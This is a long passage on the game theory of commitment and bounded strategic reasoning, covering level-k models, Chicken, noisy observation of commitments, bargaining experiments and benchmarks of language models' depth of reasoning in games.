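In the predictable game, A is the opponent's best action whatever the participant does, so anyone who trusts the opponent to be rational can play c and count on 12. In the open game, each of the opponent's four actions is rational under some belief. A level-k reasoner at level 2 or above still expects B or C, and so values the game at more than 12. A participant who trusts the opponent to be rational but has no idea which action they will choose might treat all four as equally likely. Action a is then worth 9 on average, so she prefers the predictable game.

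Halevy and colleagues analysed 343 choices by participants who had found the right action in the predictable game. In 55 per cent of these choices, the participant valued the predictable game at least as highly as the open one, which level-k and cognitive hierarchy models rule out. The share was 63.5 per cent among the 197 choices where the price indicated that the participant was confident in the opponent's rationality. Excluding people who might simply like smaller games lowered the overall share to about 50 per cent.

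It is less clear that these participants thought the opponent was smarter than they were. They priced the games against both an undergraduate and a doctoral student in economics. If worry about a cleverer opponent were the reason people did not fit the model, fewer should have fitted it against the doctoral student than against the undergraduate. Of the 144 participants whom Halevy and colleagues could compare, 12.5 per cent fitted the model only against the undergraduate and 16 per cent only against the doctoral student. The other 72 per cent fitted it against both or neither. Many people seem to find opponents hard to predict whoever they are.

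A visible binding commitment turns Chicken from something like the open game into something like the predictable one. Without it, a rational rival might go straight or swerve, depending on what she expects the other driver to do. Once she has seen the other driver throw away the steering wheel, her only sensible reply is to swerve. Binding may therefore be especially attractive to a person who trusts her rival to be rational but cannot follow the rival's reasoning, because she no longer needs to follow it. Level-k models do not predict this motive for joining a race to commit, and no experiment has looked for it. Binding has this advantage only if the rival is still free to reply, and a person who overlooks this is likely to crash when both can bind at the same time.

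### Theory of mind during play

Psychologists have studied the related question of how many nested mental states people take into account while they play. In *What Do You Think I Think You Think?* (2002), Hedden and Zhang used games in which two players take turns deciding whether to stop or move on to the next set of payoffs. The first player decides, then the second, then the first again, so the first player has to start by predicting what the second will do. With first-order theory of mind, she might assume that the second player only compares the current payoff with the next one. With second-order theory of mind, she realises that the second player is also thinking about what she will do at the end.

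Most of the adults in the experiment began with the first-order assumption that their opponents would not look ahead. When their opponents did look ahead, some players switched to second-order reasoning over repeated games, but many did not. As in a commitment race, the players could see each other's moves and had to anticipate replies. They corrected their expectations only slowly as they gained experience with an opponent, and in many versions of the race an agent has no such experience to learn from.

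A driver needs only first-order reasoning to expect that a rival who sees her discard her steering wheel will swerve. Second-order reasoning becomes useful when she considers what the rival will infer from her behaviour, such as whether the rival will suspect that she has a spare wheel. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2017), in *Negotiating with Other Minds*, tested how much each order helped simulated agents that took turns making offers to trade coloured chips, without knowing each other's goals. First-order theory of mind helped only a little, but second-order helped a great deal because an agent could then consider what its partner would learn from its offers. In the same researchers' earlier simulations of purely competitive games, both orders helped and higher orders added little.

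De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij also had people negotiate with the simulated agents. People used second-order theory of mind without prompting when their partner was capable of it too. They did better than the people in Hedden and Zhang's study, perhaps because negotiators naturally wonder how an offer will look to the other side. Threats raise the same question, so the negotiation result may be the better guide to how people would handle them.

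### Language models and the limits of the games

Researchers have tested language models on many of the same games. *CHBench* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) paired six models with one another: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen-max. The models played 15 games for 30 rounds each, and the study fitted both a level-k model and a Poisson cognitive hierarchy to 14,400 choices. The models' average levels ranged from 0.66 to 1.13 in the level-k fit and from 0.44 to 1.25 in the cognitive hierarchy fit. All of these are below the 1.5 that Camerer, Ho and Chong found for people, though the games differed. The two fits also ranked the models differently, with Llama 3.1 70B highest in one and third highest in the other.

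Showing models the results of previous rounds raised their averages, to between 1.03 and 1.54 in the level-k fit. Letting each model first discuss the game with a copy of itself acting as an adviser lowered the average for every model except DeepSeek-V3. The same model can therefore appear to reason at quite different depths depending on its prompt. A model that knows how a rival behaved earlier may be better prepared to respond to that rival's commitments, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

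Liu and colleagues used at most four levels (0 to 3) because adding a fifth hardly improved the fit. They conclude that four levels are enough to describe these models, but the games themselves may partly explain the result. When each player has only two or three actions, a high level soon has to repeat what a lower level did. In ordinary Chicken, levels 1, 3 and 5 all go straight, so they can't be told apart however many games are observed. Two of the classic games they used, Hawk-Dove and Snowdrift, usually have the same structure as Chicken.

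Zhang and Sarkar (2026) turn this objection into a requirement in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*. A game can measure depth up to some level only if every level up to that point leads to a different action. They show that a negotiation game from earlier work fails this requirement, because if level 0 claims some of the items, level 1 claims the rest and level 2 claims the same items as level 0. Zhang and Sarkar are also concerned that models have read about the standard games. They cite experiments in which models did much worse when random payoffs replaced a named game, and others in which models kept to the familiar strategy after changed payoffs made it wrong. The same concern applies to Chicken, since the discarded steering wheel is a stock example.

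Their own four games are either new or altered versions of existing ones. In the first, players ask for an amount from 50 to 70 and earn a bonus of 24 for asking for exactly two less than the opponent, or 8 for one less. The second places five players in a ring. Its best answers at successive levels of reasoning are 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13, so a model cannot succeed by subtracting the same number each time. The third is an auction in which losers also pay their bids. The fourth is a version of the Nash demand game in which two players each claim part of 20. If the claims add up to more than 20, the player who claimed more gets nothing and the other gets 80 per cent of its claim. Of the four games, this one is closest to the clashing demands in a commitment race.

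Zhang and Sarkar tested four models released in 2026, at depths from 1 to 10. In one condition, they told the model its opponent's level of sophistication, in words for the lower levels and as a number for the higher ones. In the other, the model could look up 30 of the opponent's past moves and had to infer the level from them. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers, first when the model was told the level, then when it had to infer it from the least noisy records.

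| | Altered 11–20 | Auction | Demand game | Five-player ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 / 81.0 | 54.0 / 14.0 | 49.0 / 2.0 | 41.1 / 61.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91.0 / 90.5 | 92.5 / 10.0 | 83.5 / 1.0 | 86.0 / 64.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.5 / 90.0 | 87.5 / 14.0 | 88.0 / 2.5 | 71.1 / 65.6 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 89.5 / 80.5 | 91.0 / 18.0 | 86.5 / 0.5 | 86.7 / 55.0 |

When they know the opponent's level, three of the models can carry out far more steps than people did in any of the experiments above. This tests ability separately from beliefs about the opponent, much as Chen and colleagues did with computer opponents. It does not show how many steps a model would take without being told whom it was facing. Zhang and Sarkar cite Kader and Lee (2024), who replicated other guessing games and estimated that reasoning models take about three steps and people fewer than two.

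Sonnet 4.6's individual steps were correct, but it usually stopped one level short when the target was above level 4. If the scoring allows for errors of one level, Sonnet scores between 91 and 100 per cent when it is told the level, about as good as the best of the other three models. In a commitment game, though, an error of one level can be as bad as not reasoning at all. Against a level-2 rival, for example, a player one level short of the right reply also commits, and the two crash.

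Inferring the level was much harder in some games than in others. In the auction, most answers were off by one level, but in the demand game they were far off, and no model was exactly right more than 2.5 per cent of the time. An agent often has only a rival's past behaviour to go on, so the second number in each cell is probably the better guide to a real encounter.

### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

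Riemer, Ashktorab, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2025) make a distinction that helps explain some of these failures. In *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, they call the ability to predict what another agent will do "literal" theory of mind, and the ability to adapt sensibly to that agent "functional" theory of mind. Most tests consist of questions about a story or a partner, which measure only the literal kind. They tested open models, including several from Meta's Llama family, and many predicted their partners well but failed to adapt, even when the partner followed a very simple rule. A person who says her opponent always plays rock will normally play paper, but Riemer and colleagues argue that researchers cannot assume this consistency in a language model.

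The newer models that Zhang and Sarkar tested showed a similar gap between stated beliefs and actions at both ends of the scale. Against a level-0 opponent, they often identified its move correctly and then reasoned several steps too far. Against a level-9 opponent, they identified the move almost exactly, but in the altered 11–20 game, where the right answer was 50, they went back to the level-0 answer of 70 in 64 of 80 trials. Between these extremes, their stated beliefs and actions mostly agreed, at least when the records were clear. A model might therefore correctly predict that its rival will not respond to a commitment and still commit itself. In the game from the last section, that mistake against a level-0 rival lowers the expected payoff from 1.5 to 1.

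Models answered correctly more often when their written reasoning mentioned that the opponent was thinking about the model's own choice. Sonnet 4.6 was right in 40.3 per cent of those trials and 19.3 per cent of the others, and the other three models showed smaller differences in the same direction. This doesn't establish that this reasoning caused the better answers, since both may be more likely in easy trials. Zhang and Sarkar add that models which reason this way more often also reach the right depth more often, but Sonnet doesn't fit that pattern. It reasoned about the opponent's view in only 6 per cent of trials, compared with 66 per cent for DeepSeek v4 Pro, yet the figures imply that it was right about 21 per cent of the time overall, compared with about 18 per cent for DeepSeek. All these classifications depend on a single language model, Claude Opus 4.8, which scored every piece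 of reasoning.

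## Seeing that a rival has committed

The Chicken calculations assumed that a player who waits learns, at no cost and without error, whether its rival is bound. In practice, a follower may misread what it sees, or may have to spend time or money finding out. In the 1990s economists showed that, in theory, even a tiny error or cost of this kind could eliminate the advantage of committing first. Their argument needs a follower who is certain what the leader will do. People and machines that reason only a few steps may lack that certainty, so the argument may apply less to them than to perfect reasoners.

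### How a little noise can cancel a commitment

Models of commitment usually assume that one player moves first and that the other sees the move perfectly. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell 1995) drops only the second assumption. The table below shows a game with the same structure as Bagwell's example. Its payoffs, in German marks with the leader's first, come from an experiment in *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller 1998). Huck and Müller modelled the payoffs on a market with two firms, and the action names here refer to that market.

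| | Follower cuts output | Follower holds output |
|---|---|---|
| Leader expands | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader holds output | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

Whatever the follower does, the leader earns 1.60 more by holding than by expanding. So if the firms choose at the same time, the leader holds, the follower's best reply is to hold too, and the leader gets 3.20. If the leader moves first and the follower sees the move, the leader does better by expanding. The follower then cuts, which earns it 2.40 instead of 0.80, and the leader gets 4.80.

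Now suppose the follower sees only a report of the leader's move, and the report is wrong one time in a hundred. In the only equilibrium where neither player randomises, both hold, and the leader gets 3.20, the same as if it had not moved first. If both players expected the leader to expand, the follower would dismiss any report to the contrary as an error and cut output regardless. The leader would then do better by holding, which would give it 6.40 instead of 4.80. If both players expect the leader to hold, the follower ignores any report of expansion and holds. The leader would get only 1.60 by expanding, so it holds as expected.

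Bayes' rule shows where the certainty enters. If the follower starts with a belief μ that the leader expands, and reports are accurate with probability a, then after a report of holding its belief falls to

μ(1 − a) / [μ(1 − a) + (1 − μ)a].

When μ is 1, a contrary report leaves the follower's belief at 1 unless the report is perfectly accurate. When μ is 0.9 and a is 0.99, the same report lowers the belief to 8 per cent. With these payoffs the follower cuts if it thinks expansion more likely than not, so it heeds a contrary report whenever its own doubt, 1 − μ, is larger than the report's error rate. Bagwell's result holds only if the follower's doubt is smaller than the error rate, and in an equilibrium without randomising the follower has no doubt.

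Chicken is a partial exception. Under Bagwell's theorem, as Huck and Müller set it out, the noisy game has the same non-random equilibria as the game with simultaneous moves. The leader's favourite outcome is not one of these in the market game, but it is in Chicken, because going straight against a rival who swerves is already an equilibrium. Noise therefore leaves that outcome possible but no longer guaranteed. The opposite outcome also becomes an equilibrium. A follower who is sure the leader will swerve dismisses the sight of a car without a steering wheel as a mistake and goes straight, and a leader who expects this swerves.

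### An equilibrium that keeps the advantage

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's result depends on ruling out players who randomise. They showed that if players can use mixed strategies, choosing actions with set probabilities, Bagwell's game always has an equilibrium that comes close to the full first-mover outcome when the noise is small.

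With the payoffs above and 99 per cent accuracy, the leader in this equilibrium expands 99 per cent of the time. A follower who receives a report of expansion cuts output. A report of holding is as likely to be false as true, which leaves the follower indifferent between cutting and holding. It cuts 49 per cent of the time and holds the other 51, which makes the leader indifferent between its own two moves. The leader earns about 4.78 on average, compared with 4.80 under perfect observation and 3.20 with no advantage. At 90 per cent accuracy it still earns 4.60.

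The leader keeps its advantage because it is slightly unpredictable, which gives the follower a reason to read the report. This arrangement looks fragile because a leader who is indifferent between expanding and holding has no particular reason to expand exactly 99% of the time. Huck and Müller suggest reading the probabilities as shares of a population in which most leaders always expand and a few always hold.

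In a third equilibrium, the leader expands only 1 per cent of the time. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, computed all three for Bagwell's own payoffs and found that the one with frequent commitment exists when the report is at least 75 per cent accurate. Theorists disagree about which equilibrium players would reach. Under Van Damme and Hurkens's theory of selection, players reach the one that favours the leader. According to *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014), Oechssler and Schlag found that almost all of the learning and evolutionary processes they simulated or analysed led to the outcome in which the leader has no advantage.

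The mixed-strategy reply has limits in larger games. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, proved that, except in games with special payoffs, small noise preserves an outcome close to at least one of those possible under perfect observation. But Bhaskar (2009), in *Commitment and observability in a contracting environment*, found that this approximation fails when the leader must first buy an essential input from a supplier who sets the price. A leader that depends on someone else to carry out its commitment may not be able to rely on that commitment.

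The first-mover advantage can also be restored if the leader has private information. *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information* (Maggi, 1999) studies leaders who know something about themselves that the follower does not, such as their costs. Even if the follower can work out what each kind of leader would do, it doesn't know which kind it faces, so it learns something from the report of the leader's move. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer recount that when the noise in the report is small, the outcome is then close to the full first-mover one in most cases, and neither player has to randomise.

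### Paying to look

Charging the follower a fee to observe the leader's move causes the same problem as noise, even if the observation is exact and the fee is small. A follower already certain that the leader has expanded gains nothing by paying, so it doesn't look. The leader anticipates this and chooses as it would in the simultaneous game. Várdy proved in 2004 that in such games, however small the fee, no equilibrium without randomising gives the leader any advantage. He also found a mixed equilibrium that preserves the whole advantage if the fee is low enough.

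That way out is unavailable when the leader can choose any amount on a continuous scale, because under fairly general conditions no mixed equilibrium then exists. Morgan and Várdy (2013) show in *The Fragility of Commitment* that in many standard games of this sort, if looking has even a small cost for the follower, the players get exactly the payoffs they would get if the follower could not look at all.

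They also found that commitment regains its value when players are less than fully rational. They used quantal response, a model in which players choose better options more often than worse ones. In the market game, errors give the follower a reason to look. If leaders who mean to expand hold by mistake 5 per cent of the time, a follower who cuts without looking loses 1.60 in each of those cases, so a look is worth 0.08. The follower will therefore pay any fee below that to look, which gives the leader a reason to expand. If the error rate falls to 1 per cent, the most the follower would pay falls to 0.016.

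Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer doubt that commitments lose their value in practice. They define the value of information as what the follower gains by seeing the leader's move when the leader doesn't know whether it is being watched. This value is zero if the follower already predicts the move with certainty, and positive if the follower has any doubt that could change its reply. They think complete certainty about another person's unseen behaviour is a strong assumption, since nobody can rule out that the other is irrational or has unusual preferences or beliefs. Their argument is mostly about realism and leaves open whether the doubt is large enough to justify the cost of looking.

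The outcome is different when the follower cannot choose whether to see the leader's move. In one of Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's examples, a leader can expand or hold, and the follower learns the move with a fixed probability that the leader knows. The leader always expands if that probability is at least three quarters and always holds if it is two thirds or less. In the first case, the leader keeps its advantage even though the follower gains nothing from the information, because the follower cannot ignore it.

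The value of commitment also depends on what the follower can observe. Morgan and Várdy compared two kinds of competition in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (2007). When the follower can pay to see how much effort the leader made, commitment loses all its value, however small the fee. When the follower can pay to see how effective the effort was, commitment keeps its value if the fee is small. This is probably because effectiveness depends partly on luck, so a follower who has correctly guessed the effort can still learn something by looking. Similarly, a driver who is sure her rival tried to remove his steering wheel may still want to know whether it came off.

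### What followers did with unreliable reports

Huck and Müller tested Bagwell's prediction at Humboldt University in Berlin in early 1998. In the main sessions, 120 economics undergraduates played the market game above for five rounds. Each student was a leader or a follower throughout and never met the same opponent twice. The labels were neutral and did not mention firms or output. One group of 40 had perfect information, a second had reports that were 99 per cent accurate, and a third had reports that were 90 per cent accurate. The leader put a decision inside an envelope and drew a numbered chip from an urn of 100. The number determined whether the experimenters wrote the true move or the false one on the outside. Another 22 students later played ten rounds at 90 per cent accuracy.

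| Accuracy of report | Leaders | Expanded in first round | Expanded in last round | Expanded, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 15 | 14 | 77% |
| 99% | 20 | 13 | 19 | 83% |
| 90%, five rounds | 20 | 7 | 14 | 51% |
| 90%, ten rounds | 11 | 3 | 9 | 71% |

In Bagwell's equilibrium, no leader expands in either noisy condition. First-round behaviour at 90 per cent accuracy leaned that way, but leaders moved towards expanding as they gained experience. By the last round at 99 per cent accuracy, all but one leader expanded, more than under perfect information. Huck and Müller attributed the lower figure under perfect information to boredom. Of the 23 decisions to hold in that group, they could trace only three to an earlier bad experience with expanding.

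The pattern arose because followers mostly treated the report as if it were the move itself. In the noisy games they held output after a report of expansion only 7.5 per cent of the time, compared with 10.4 per cent after an actual expansion under perfect information. Across the three noisy sessions, they answered 88 of 102 reports of holding by holding. Followers in the mixed equilibrium would have ignored many more of those reports, about half at 99 per cent accuracy and over a third at 90. Huck and Müller could not reject the mixed equilibrium for experienced players, partly because so few reports of holding arrived late in the sessions. A simpler description is that followers believed the reports and leaders learned this.

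The published version of Huck and Müller's paper (2000) covers four variants of the game and also finds no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players. In a 2004 experiment, Morgan and Várdy charged followers a fee to see the leader's move instead of adding noise to what they saw. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer report that commitment kept its value when the fee was low and lost it when the fee was high. Real followers seem willing to pay to find out what the leader did, but only up to a limit.

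Neither experiment measured how many steps its participants reasoned, but the cognitive hierarchy model could explain the first rounds. A level-1 leader thinks followers reply at random, so it holds. If a share φ of followers heed the report and the rest reply at random, expanding is the better choice when φ(2a − 1) is above one half, where a is the report's accuracy. With an average of 1.5 steps, a level-2 leader thinks that 60 per cent of followers are at level 1 and heed the report. The expression then equals 0.59 at 99 per cent accuracy, so the leader expands, and 0.48 at 90 per cent, just too low for it to expand. The model therefore predicts that 55 per cent of leaders expand under perfect or 99 per cent accurate information, and 30 per cent at 90 per cent accuracy. In the first rounds, 75, 65 and 32 per cent did, respectively. The model correctly predicts fewer expansions at 90 per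 cent accuracy and comes close to the observed share, but with an average of 1.7 steps it would predict no drop.

The followers' behaviour is clearer evidence against the plain level-k model. In that model, a level-2 follower is certain it faces a level-1 leader, who always holds. When a noisy report indicates an expansion, the follower therefore treats it as an error and holds, for the same reason as the follower in Bagwell's equilibrium. Very few followers did this. In the cognitive hierarchy model, every follower above level 0 believes that some leaders choose at random, and at both noise levels this belief is enough to make them all act on the report.

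### What a look is worth to a level-1 driver

The same reasoning applies to the Chicken game with a commitment stage. With the original level 0, a level-1 follower thinks there is an even chance that its rival is bound to go straight, and that an unbound rival goes straight half the time. It therefore expects the rival to go straight with probability three quarters. If the follower can't see whether its rival has committed, it does better to swerve, because swerving has an expected payoff of 1.25, compared with 1 for going straight.

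Suppose the follower gets a signal about whether the rival is bound, with accuracy a of at least one half. If the signal is that the rival is bound, the follower swerves. If the signal is that the rival is free, the follower puts the chance that the rival is bound at 1 − a, so the chance of meeting a car going straight is 1 − a/2. Going straight is better only if this chance is below two thirds, which requires a to be above two thirds. The follower therefore acts on the signal when a is above two thirds and swerves regardless of the signal when a is below it.

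Following a signal that is right with probability a earns the follower 0.75 + 0.75a on average. A perfect signal yields 1.50, so the follower would pay up to 0.25 to see it. The follower would pay up to 0.24 for a signal that is right 99 per cent of the time and up to 0.175 for one that is right 90 per cent of the time. A small amount of noise barely reduces the value of looking, whereas in Bagwell's argument it entirely removes the advantage of moving first.

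A level-3 player is certain that its rival has already committed, so it would pay nothing to check, and nor would a player certain that its rival has not committed. If the rival has committed with probability β, and uncommitted rivals still drive at random, a follower would pay at most the smaller of β and (1 − β)/2 to learn for certain whether the rival has committed.

| Chance that the rival is bound | Best action without looking | Most it is worth paying to look |
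|---|---|---|
| 0 | go straight | 0 |
| 2% | go straight | 0.02 |
| 33% | either | 0.33 |
| 50% | swerve | 0.25 |
| 90% | swerve | 0.05 |
| 100% | swerve | 0 |

A follower who is unsure about its rival therefore has the most reason to watch. A more sophisticated player who has worked out what the rival must have done has less reason, and may not look if looking takes any effort. Shallow reasoners' uncertainty can make commitments more likely to be noticed, which gives leaders more reason to make them. A follower near the bottom of the table swerves without looking. Its rival benefits from the general expectation that drivers commit, and could go straight without removing the wheel.

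Looking to see whether a rival has committed helps the follower only if it might change the follower's action. Suppose drivers in a game of chicken follow a cognitive hierarchy with an average of 1.5 steps of reasoning, in which about 55 per cent commit to going straight. Most of the uncommitted drivers are at level 1 and go straight when they see no commitment, so an uncommitted driver goes straight about 88 per cent of the time. A follower who knew this would swerve whether or not its rival had committed, so it would gain nothing by looking.

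The larger difficulty is that a level-1 player's doubt comes from what the modeller assumed about level 0. If level 0 never thinks of binding itself, a level-1 player sets β to 0 and is certain that its rival has not committed. It would not give up any payoff to look, and it would dismiss a blurred glimpse of a car without a steering wheel as a mistake. Bagwell's problem returns, this time because the follower has never considered that a rival might commit. Shallow reasoning helps only if the player knows that commitment is possible and looks for it.

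The experiments do not test whether agents notice that a rival has committed. Huck and Müller told every follower that the leader had already moved, what the possible moves were, and exactly how often the report of the leader's move would be wrong. An agent in a real standoff may not know any of these things. Some followers will also avoid looking on purpose, because a threat is less likely to work on an agent that has not seen it. In Poulsen and Roos's *Do People Make Strategic Moves?* (2009), people took substantial time to learn to do this.

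### Commitments that nobody announces

A follower may also have to infer a commitment from how a rival behaves, as in security games, which model a defender guarding targets against an attacker. In the usual solution, as Conitzer (2016) explains in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, the defender commits to a mixed strategy, such as patrolling each of two gates on half of all days. The justification is that the attacker can learn these frequencies by watching the patrols over many days before striking. If the attacker could not watch, Conitzer notes, an equilibrium of the simultaneous-move game would be the more natural prediction. The paper studies cases where the attacker can observe only some aspects of the defender's actions.

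An attacker needs time to learn how often guards patrol a target. If they patrol a gate half the time, an attacker who watches it for 100 days can estimate the rate with a standard error of 5 percentage points, which is barely enough to tell 50 per cent from 60. Until then, the defender's commitment to an exact rate has little influence on the attacker, who acts on a rough estimate and prior beliefs.

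A commitment to always do the same thing is easier to spot. Suppose a driver thinks that 2 per cent of rivals have secretly bound themselves to going straight and the rest choose at random between going straight and swerving. Each time the rival goes straight, the odds that it is bound double. After five times in a row, the chance is about 40 per cent, above the one third at which swerving becomes the better choice. A driver who only counted how often the rival went straight, without thinking about why, could reach the same decision.

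The follower can't infer commitment from a rival's record of going straight if unbound drivers also go straight in the games the follower has watched. Level-1 drivers in the commitment game go straight when they see no commitment, so even a perfect record fits bound and unbound drivers equally well. To tell them apart, the follower would have to see the rival meet a car that had visibly lost its steering wheel. An unbound level-1 driver would swerve and a bound one would crash, so the clearest proof of an unannounced commitment comes only after a crash.

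## Believing the commitment and giving way to it

A follower that sees a rival's commitment must still predict what the rival will do and decide whether to yield. Unless the commitment is binding, that prediction depends on how the follower thinks the rival reasons. In bargaining experiments, some people refuse to yield even to commitments that they know the other side cannot revoke.

### What a commitment suggests about the rival

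In Schipper and Zhou's strong level-k thinking, a player assumes its opponent reasons at the highest level, below the player's own, that fits the moves so far. The player therefore tries to make sense of a surprising move before dismissing it as a mistake. If no lower level fits, the player returns to its starting belief, which usually means treating the opponent as random.

In the Chicken game with a commitment stage, a level-1 player waits and a level-2 player commits by removing its steering wheel. Suppose a level-2 player finds its wheel stuck and then sees that the rival has removed its own. It expected a level-1 rival, which would have waited, so it can only conclude that the rival acted at random. One level-2 player therefore cannot recognise another. The player with the stuck wheel still swerves, because swerving is worth 1 and crashing 0.

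Now suppose the rival keeps its wheel and only announces that it will go straight, and that making the announcement takes a little effort. A level-1 player would not bother, because it thinks the other driver moves at random whatever it hears. A level-2 player that hears the announcement therefore takes the speaker for level 0. Against a random driver, going straight is worth 2 and swerving 1.5, so the level-2 player ignores the announcement and goes straight. The rival would have done better to stay silent, because the level-2 player would then have taken it for a level-1 player about to go straight, and would have swerved.

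A fine for swerving fails in the same way. The earlier calculation, in which a level-2 follower yields to a leader who faces a fine, assumed that the leader had not chosen the fine. If the leader chose it and took a little trouble to arrange it, the follower can infer something about the leader from that choice. No level-1 player would have arranged the fine, so the level-2 follower again concludes that the leader is random, and goes straight. Each higher level expects the level below to ignore fines, so no level arranges one, and every level that sees one attributes it to random play.

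These results depend on whether the fine or announcement costs anything to arrange and on how level 0 is assumed to behave. If it costs nothing, a level-1 player might as well arrange it, since it means to go straight anyway. A level-2 follower can then still believe it faces a level-1 player, so it swerves. Announcements work in Ellingsen and Östling's model because level 0 is assumed to tell the truth. Only the binding commitment gets the same reply under all these assumptions.

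*Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information* (Lin, 2022) uses a less abrupt model of inference, the dynamic cognitive hierarchy, which Lin and Palfrey developed. Each player starts with the same beliefs as in the ordinary cognitive hierarchy and updates them by Bayes' rule after every move. A strategic player always allows for a level-0 opponent, which might do anything, so it can explain any move. A level-1 player believes its rival is level 0, and nothing the rival does can change that belief. It still swerves when it sees that its rival has no steering wheel, because the rival can no longer swerve.

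Players at higher levels learn more from seeing a commitment. If players average 1.5 steps of reasoning, a level-3 player starts by thinking that 28 per cent of rivals are at level 0, 41 per cent at level 1 and 31 per cent at level 2. In the commitment game, level 0 binds itself half the time, level 1 never does and level 2 always does. After seeing a commitment, the level-3 player therefore puts the chance that the rival did it on purpose at 69 per cent. Under strong level-k thinking, it would be certain. Schipper and Zhou suggest that the cognitive hierarchy may suit settings in which players have had time to learn how common each level is, and that strong level-k may suit new settings. A race that agents run only once is closer to a new setting.

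Lin tested the dynamic model on data from Bayer and Chan's dirty faces experiment. In the two-person version of the game, each player sees the other's face but not her own, and both hear that at least one face is dirty. A player who sees a clean face knows that hers is dirty. A player who sees a dirty face should wait a turn. If the other player does not claim to be dirty, she must also see a dirty face, which means the first player's face is dirty. A level-1 player learns nothing from this silence because she thinks the other player decides at random whether to make a claim.

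The dynamic model fitted the data significantly better than a version in which players don't update, so people seem to draw some inferences from what others do. But Lin reports that about half of the participants could not manage two steps of reasoning, both in this experiment and in an earlier one by Weber. Later researchers saw similar failures when people played against fully rational robots. So even if followers notice a rival's commitment and know what it rules out, many may fail to work out what it implies about the rival's thinking.

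### Commitments with a price for backing down

In *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility*, Chen, Wang and Zong (2023) let responders in an ultimatum game choose how firmly to commit themselves. In the standard game, a proposer offers a division of some money and a responder accepts or rejects it. In their version, before seeing the offer, the responder named a minimum acceptable offer and a cost she would pay if she later accepted less.

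How much a minimum helps the responder depends on the cost of accepting less. Suppose the players divide 10 euros and get nothing if they fail to agree. The responder names a minimum of 5 and a cost of 2. If the proposer offers 3, the responder can accept and keep 1, or reject and get nothing. A purely selfish responder accepts, and a proposer who foresees this has no reason to offer 5. If the cost is 5 or more, the responder can't gain by accepting anything below her minimum.

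Fewer than 40 per cent of responders chose a cost high enough to make their commitment fully credible. When responders did, proposers were more likely to give in and offered more. This suggests that many proposers considered both the number the responder named and whether she would stand by it. A level-1 follower cannot take that extra step when a leader accepts a fine.

The responders' choices are harder to explain. A low cost might be a sign of shallow reasoning, since a responder who thinks offers come at random has no reason to commit. But Chen, Wang and Zong also found that women, and people who dislike unequal outcomes, were more likely to make partly credible commitments. A responder who dislikes inequality may not need such a high cost to hold firm. Suppose that falling a euro behind the proposer bothers her as much as losing 50 cents. If she names a minimum of 5 and a cost of 2,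 accepting an offer of 4 leaves her with 2 euros and the proposer with 6. Being 4 euros behind bothers her as much as losing 2 euros, so she is no better off than if she had rejected the offer. Accepting 3 or less would leave her worse off. With offers in whole euros, a selfish responder would need a cost of 4 to be as firm.

In another treatment, the experimenters told responders the smallest share the proposer would accept. Chen, Wang and Zong concluded that leaving more room for a deal was probably not why responders chose partly credible commitments. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) describes the proposer's minimum as a commitment too, and reports that knowing it did not change how responders committed. This fits poorly with the idea of a commitment race, in which whoever learns of the other's commitment in time is supposed to adapt. If a proposer insists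 on 6 euros out of 10, a responder who binds herself to 5 rules out any agreement. In the same experiment, though, proposers did yield to credible responders. People may be more willing to adapt when making an offer than when setting their own demand.

Binding minimums also raised offers in an earlier ultimatum experiment, which Schmitt, Shupp and colleagues reported in *Pre-commitment and personality* (2008). Responders who had named a binding minimum behaved more as game theory predicts. *Personality Preferences and Pre-Commitment*, apparently an earlier version of the study, describes one design with a binding minimum and another with a non-binding one. In a related experiment that Chlaß and Miettinen recount, Fershtman and Gneezy let one side bargain through a delegate whose pay the other side could see, and this helped whichever side sent the delegate. People can evidently take account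 of someone else's incentives when an experimenter explains them clearly.

### A binding minimum in a 12-euro bargain

Chlaß and Miettinen removed doubt about whether commitments were credible by making them impossible to revoke. They recruited 288 students in Jena, Germany, and had pairs divide 12 euros in whole-euro amounts. If a pair failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing, so a pair earned 10 euros more by agreeing. Participants kept the same role for 16 rounds and met a new opponent each round.

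One third of the participants played an ultimatum game in which the responder set a minimum acceptable offer that the proposer could not see. In the second treatment, the proposer saw this minimum before making an offer, which made it a binding commitment. In the third, both players committed at the same time to the least they would accept, and each saw the other's commitment before the proposer made an offer. The table gives the payoffs that Chlaß and Miettinen predicted for selfish players, with the proposer's payoff listed first, and what experienced participants did.

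| Who could commit | Predicted payoffs | What experienced players did |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 12, 0 | about 80% of proposers claimed more than 6 |
| Responder | 2, 10 | about 80% of responders committed to 5 or 6 |
| Both | 2, 10 | nearly all players committed to 5 or 6 |

If the responder commits to 10, the proposer gets 2 whether or not they agree, so a selfish responder should demand that much. When both can commit, a selfish proposer should still not commit, because by waiting she can see the responder's commitment and offer exactly that amount, while committing herself could only create a conflict with it.

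No responder committed to 10. Chlaß and Miettinen estimate the average commitment at about 6.4 euros. The true average is probably nearer 6, because their method treats a commitment of 6 as anything from 6 to 6.99. Commitments were about 0.3 euros lower when both players could commit than when only the responder could.

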